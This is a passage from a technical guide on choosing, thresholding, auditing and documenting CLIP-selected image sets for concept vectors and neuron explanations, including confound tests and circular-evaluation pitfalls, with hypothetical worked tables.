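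The top-ranked images are sometimes atypical. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) describe a feature for weak staining in tissue images that may respond most strongly to empty slides. They had the vision-language model GPT-4.1 describe features from example images, then tested whether each description predicted the feature's activity on new images. For tissue, descriptions based on the most extreme images had an F1 score of 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for descriptions based on images chosen at random from the upper 60% of active images. The study ranked images by feature activation, not CLIP score, but a CLIP ranking could have similar outliers at the top.

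Adding random images to the top ones may not fix the problem. When *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* added incorrect labels under uniform sampling, the correlation between labels and activations fell for nearly every neuron, as it should. With 25 top images and 25 random ones, it fell for only 60% of neurons. Oversampling the top images is fine if the calculation then gives them less weight. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues did this and needed about 30 times fewer labels than with uniform sampling.

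### Setting a threshold from a small sample

The same weighting helps to choose a cut-off. In this invented example, a researcher sorts 50,000 images into four bands by their "striped" score and has people label 100 random images from each band.

| CLIP score | Images in the pool | Striped, out of 100 labelled | Estimated striped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.27 | 500 | 92 | 460 |
| 0.25 to 0.27 | 1,500 | 70 | 1,050 |
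| 0.23 to 0.25 | 5,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Below 0.23 | 43,000 | 1 | 430 |

The pool contains an estimated 2,940 striped images. Precision is the share of accepted images that are striped, and recall is the share of striped images that the threshold accepts.

| Threshold | Images accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 500 | 92% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 2,000 | 76% | 51% |
| 0.23 | 7,000 | 36% | 85% |

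For a CAV, 0.27 is the best of the three thresholds, since 500 images are plenty and recall hardly matters. Labelling every image for a CBM requires a compromise, and 0.25 would still miss about half of the striped images. The researcher can also use two thresholds, taking positives above 0.27 and negatives below 0.23 and leaving out the images in between. But this makes the negatives easier, which causes the problems described earlier.

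The estimates have to weight each band by its size. If we pooled the 300 labelled images above 0.23 without weighting, precision would seem to be 61% instead of 36%.

Recall is much less certain than precision. Finding one striped image among 100 in the lowest band is compatible with a true share of 0.2% to 5.4%, or about 80 to 2,300 missed images. Recall at 0.25 could therefore be from 31% to 58%, even if the estimates for the other three bands are exact.

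Each concept needs its own threshold, because concepts differ in their baseline scores, how rare they are and how well CLIP recognises them. Standardising the scores corrects only for the baselines. For "wheel" in a pool of car photos, there may be no threshold that separates visible wheels from hidden ones. The researcher should choose the threshold using half of the labels and measure its precision on the other half, because the threshold that looks best on one sample does so partly by chance.

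### Testing for confounds

A set can do well in the audit and still have a confound, a second property that most of the positives share, such as being animals.

The first test compares how often other properties occur in the positives and in the negatives. Class labels and average colours often take no extra work to collect, and the raters can note the scene and the style (photo, drawing or product picture) during the audit. Small differences may be harmless. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes, a group that includes the linear classifiers behind CAVs, identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached 0.5, and got worse above that. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, a correlation of 0.5 means, for example, that 75% of the positives and 25% of the negatives show an animal.

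High accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't rule out a confound. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes*, using 148 object concepts from Broden and a ResNet-50. For each concept, such as "horse", they trained a classifier on 50 positives and 50 negatives and collected images without the object that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second classifier with these errors as its positives. On average, the second classifiers were 74% accurate at recognising the real concept, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. The vectors of the first and second classifiers had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

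Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary vector's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Some of the overlap may be less worrying, because images mistaken for horses probably include other four-legged animals, which share real visual features with horses. Still, a vector can score well even when its training set contains no correct positives.

A better test separates the concept from its usual context. For "striped", the test uses four groups of images: striped animals, plain animals, striped objects and plain objects. The table shows how often a hypothetical vector classifies the images in each group as striped.

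| | Animals | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 90% | 40% |
| Plain | 50% | 10% |

Stripes raise the rate of positive classifications by 40 points for animals and 30 for objects. Showing an animal instead of an object raises it by 50 points for striped images and 40 for plain ones, so the vector responds more to animals than to stripes. Its accuracy would still be about 86% on a test set where 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives were animals.

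According to *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which examines probes in language models, a concept's score may correlate with a related property, but it shouldn't depend on that property once the concept is held fixed. This general requirement means that the two numbers in each row of the table should be about equal.

### Checking with a vision-language model

A vision-language model can check many more images than people can. The question should contain the written rule: "Can you see an object or animal with at least three parallel bands of alternating colour? Answer yes, no or can't tell." Asking whether a picture "fits the word striped" could lead the model to rely on association, as CLIP does. It also makes sense to ask about one image at a time, without mentioning that it came from a search for stripes. Golbari and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B for similar yes-or-no checks in their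 brain-imaging study.

Published accuracy figures vary too much to rely on. In 2025 tests by Debole and colleagues, Grounding DINO's precision was 0.97 on birds, 0.56 on faces and 0.18 on Shapes3D, and the small LLaVA model's precision varied as much. The tests left out larger models because they required too much computing power.

Meissen and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-4.1, on computer-generated faces. Given the correct names of the attributes, it identified which faces had them with an F1 score of 88.2% on sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The reference answers came from linear classifiers with errors of their own, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy may be higher. But a cluttered street photo is probably harder to label than a single face, and precision would be lower in an ordinary pool, where most images lack the concept. The safest approach is to run the checker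 on the images that people have already labelled in the audit.

That test should use images CLIP actually chose, because the checker may make the same mistakes as CLIP. Suppose 80% of the positives are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct images and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 95% of the accepted images are correct. But CLIP chose the wrong images because they resemble the concept, so the checker may accept more of them. If it accepts 70% of them, only 84% of the accepted images are correct.

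A vision-language model used to check CLIP's choices may share CLIP's errors, because LLaVA and many other such models take their image encoder from CLIP or a similar model. If the encoder misses a detail, the checker will miss it too. The models also learn from similar captions, which seldom mention hidden parts. Agreement between CLIP and the checker is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between CLIP and a person.

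### When CLIP grades its own choices

An evaluation is circular if the same model chooses the images or names and then evaluates them. The average CLIP score of a CLIP-chosen positive set will always be high, because the images were selected for their high scores. Similarly, if CLIP names a neuron "zebra" when it actually responds to striped backgrounds, CLIP will probably also give "zebra" a high score on the neuron's top images.

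Oikarinen and Weng give an example of how the judge can affect a comparison. In the test described earlier, they compared neuron names with the correct ImageNet class names using both a separate sentence encoder and CLIP's own text encoder.

| Method | Similarity according to CLIP | Similarity according to the separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| MILAN | 0.708 | 0.279 |
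| Network Dissection | 0.693 | 0.295 |

CLIP-Dissect comes first with both judges, so its lead isn't just CLIP agreeing with itself. But the order of the other two methods changes.

Replacing CLIP with a similar model doesn't fully solve the problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues compared SigLIP's judgments of neuron names with those of human raters. On a vision transformer, SigLIP and the raters ranked five naming methods in the same order. On a ResNet-50, SigLIP ranked Describe-and-Dissect fourth, while the human answers alone put it second, with a lead over CLIP-Dissect that was within the margin of error. Describe-and-Dissect came third when the researchers used SigLIP's scores as the prior for the human answers.

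Linear Explanations, which in this version is trained on labels from SigLIP, performed best in every case. On the ResNet-50, its lead over the runner-up in correlation shrank from 0.051 to 0.021 when people did all the judging. Oikarinen and colleagues consider SigLIP's rankings reliable, and they seem to be for large differences between methods, but human labels are safer for small ones.

Meissen and colleagues use GPT-4.1 both to write descriptions and to grade them, which could bias the grades. They reduce this risk by grading on new images. GPT-4.1 also scored descriptions from Qwen3-VL about as highly as its own, so it doesn't seem to favour its own wording, but the two models could still share a misconception.

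### Tests against human labels and edited images

Existing human annotations avoid this circularity, but accuracy is a poor measure of agreement with them when a concept is rare. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that some measures, including F1 score, IoU and correlation, detect both missing and extra labels.

Agreement with annotations can still come from a confound, as Klotz, Dantas and colleagues show in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). They matched each human-labelled attribute to the sparse autoencoder features that best predicted it, then tested these features on pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain or a striped belly. An image editor made the pairs, and a classifier and people checked them. A second collection pairs COCO photos with copies that have one kind of object removed.

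If the features work, those for the added attribute should switch on and those for the removed attribute should switch off. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change over all pairs, counting +1 when a matched feature switches on and −1 when they all switch off. Suppose the "striped belly" features switch on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55. If the "plain belly" features switch off in 40 pairs and on in 10, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30, and the score is 0.85.

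For one common type of autoencoder trained on CLIP embeddings of birds, the match with human labels improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, but the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. On the COCO photos, autoencoders that matched the human labels better didn't generally do better on the edited pairs. Both measures passed a basic test, because they dropped clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoders with an untrained one. Some other measures in use barely changed in this test, and one rose.

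The same test works for a concept vector trained on CLIP-chosen images. Removing the stripes from a shirt should lower its "striped" score, while replacing the savannah behind a zebra with a car park should leave the score nearly unchanged. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests also changing the concept and observing the target model's output. This checks whether the model uses the concept, since a vector can detect stripes perfectly even in a network that never uses them.

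### What to record

Rebuilding the dataset requires more information than the concept's name and a mention of CLIP. This table shows a record for an imaginary "striped" set.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Encoder | OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels, with the checksum of the weights file |
| Image preparation | Shorter side resized to 336 pixels, central square kept |
| Templates | "a photo of a striped object" and "a photo of a striped pattern", averaged |
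| Score adjustment | None |
| Image pool | ImageNet validation set, with a list of file names and checksums |
| Positives | $k$ = 200 highest scores, at most five per class, no near-duplicates |
| Negatives | 200 images from the same classes, with the search terms and random seed |
| Checker | Model version, exact question, number of images rejected |
| Audit | Written rule, two raters, 88 of 100 positives and 99 of 100 negatives correct, kappa 0.62 |

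A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. The list of chosen images matters most, because it lets others repeat the audit even if they can't reproduce the selection.

Public image pools can change after publication. LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to captioned web images. LAION, the non-profit that made it, withdrew the list in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found that it included links to child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. Both versions contain only links, so images also drop out when websites delete them. The same encoder and selection rule can then return a different top 200, and the standardised scores of the remaining images shift slightly. A researcher who moves to the new version should select the images again, compare them with the old selection,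 and repeat the audit.
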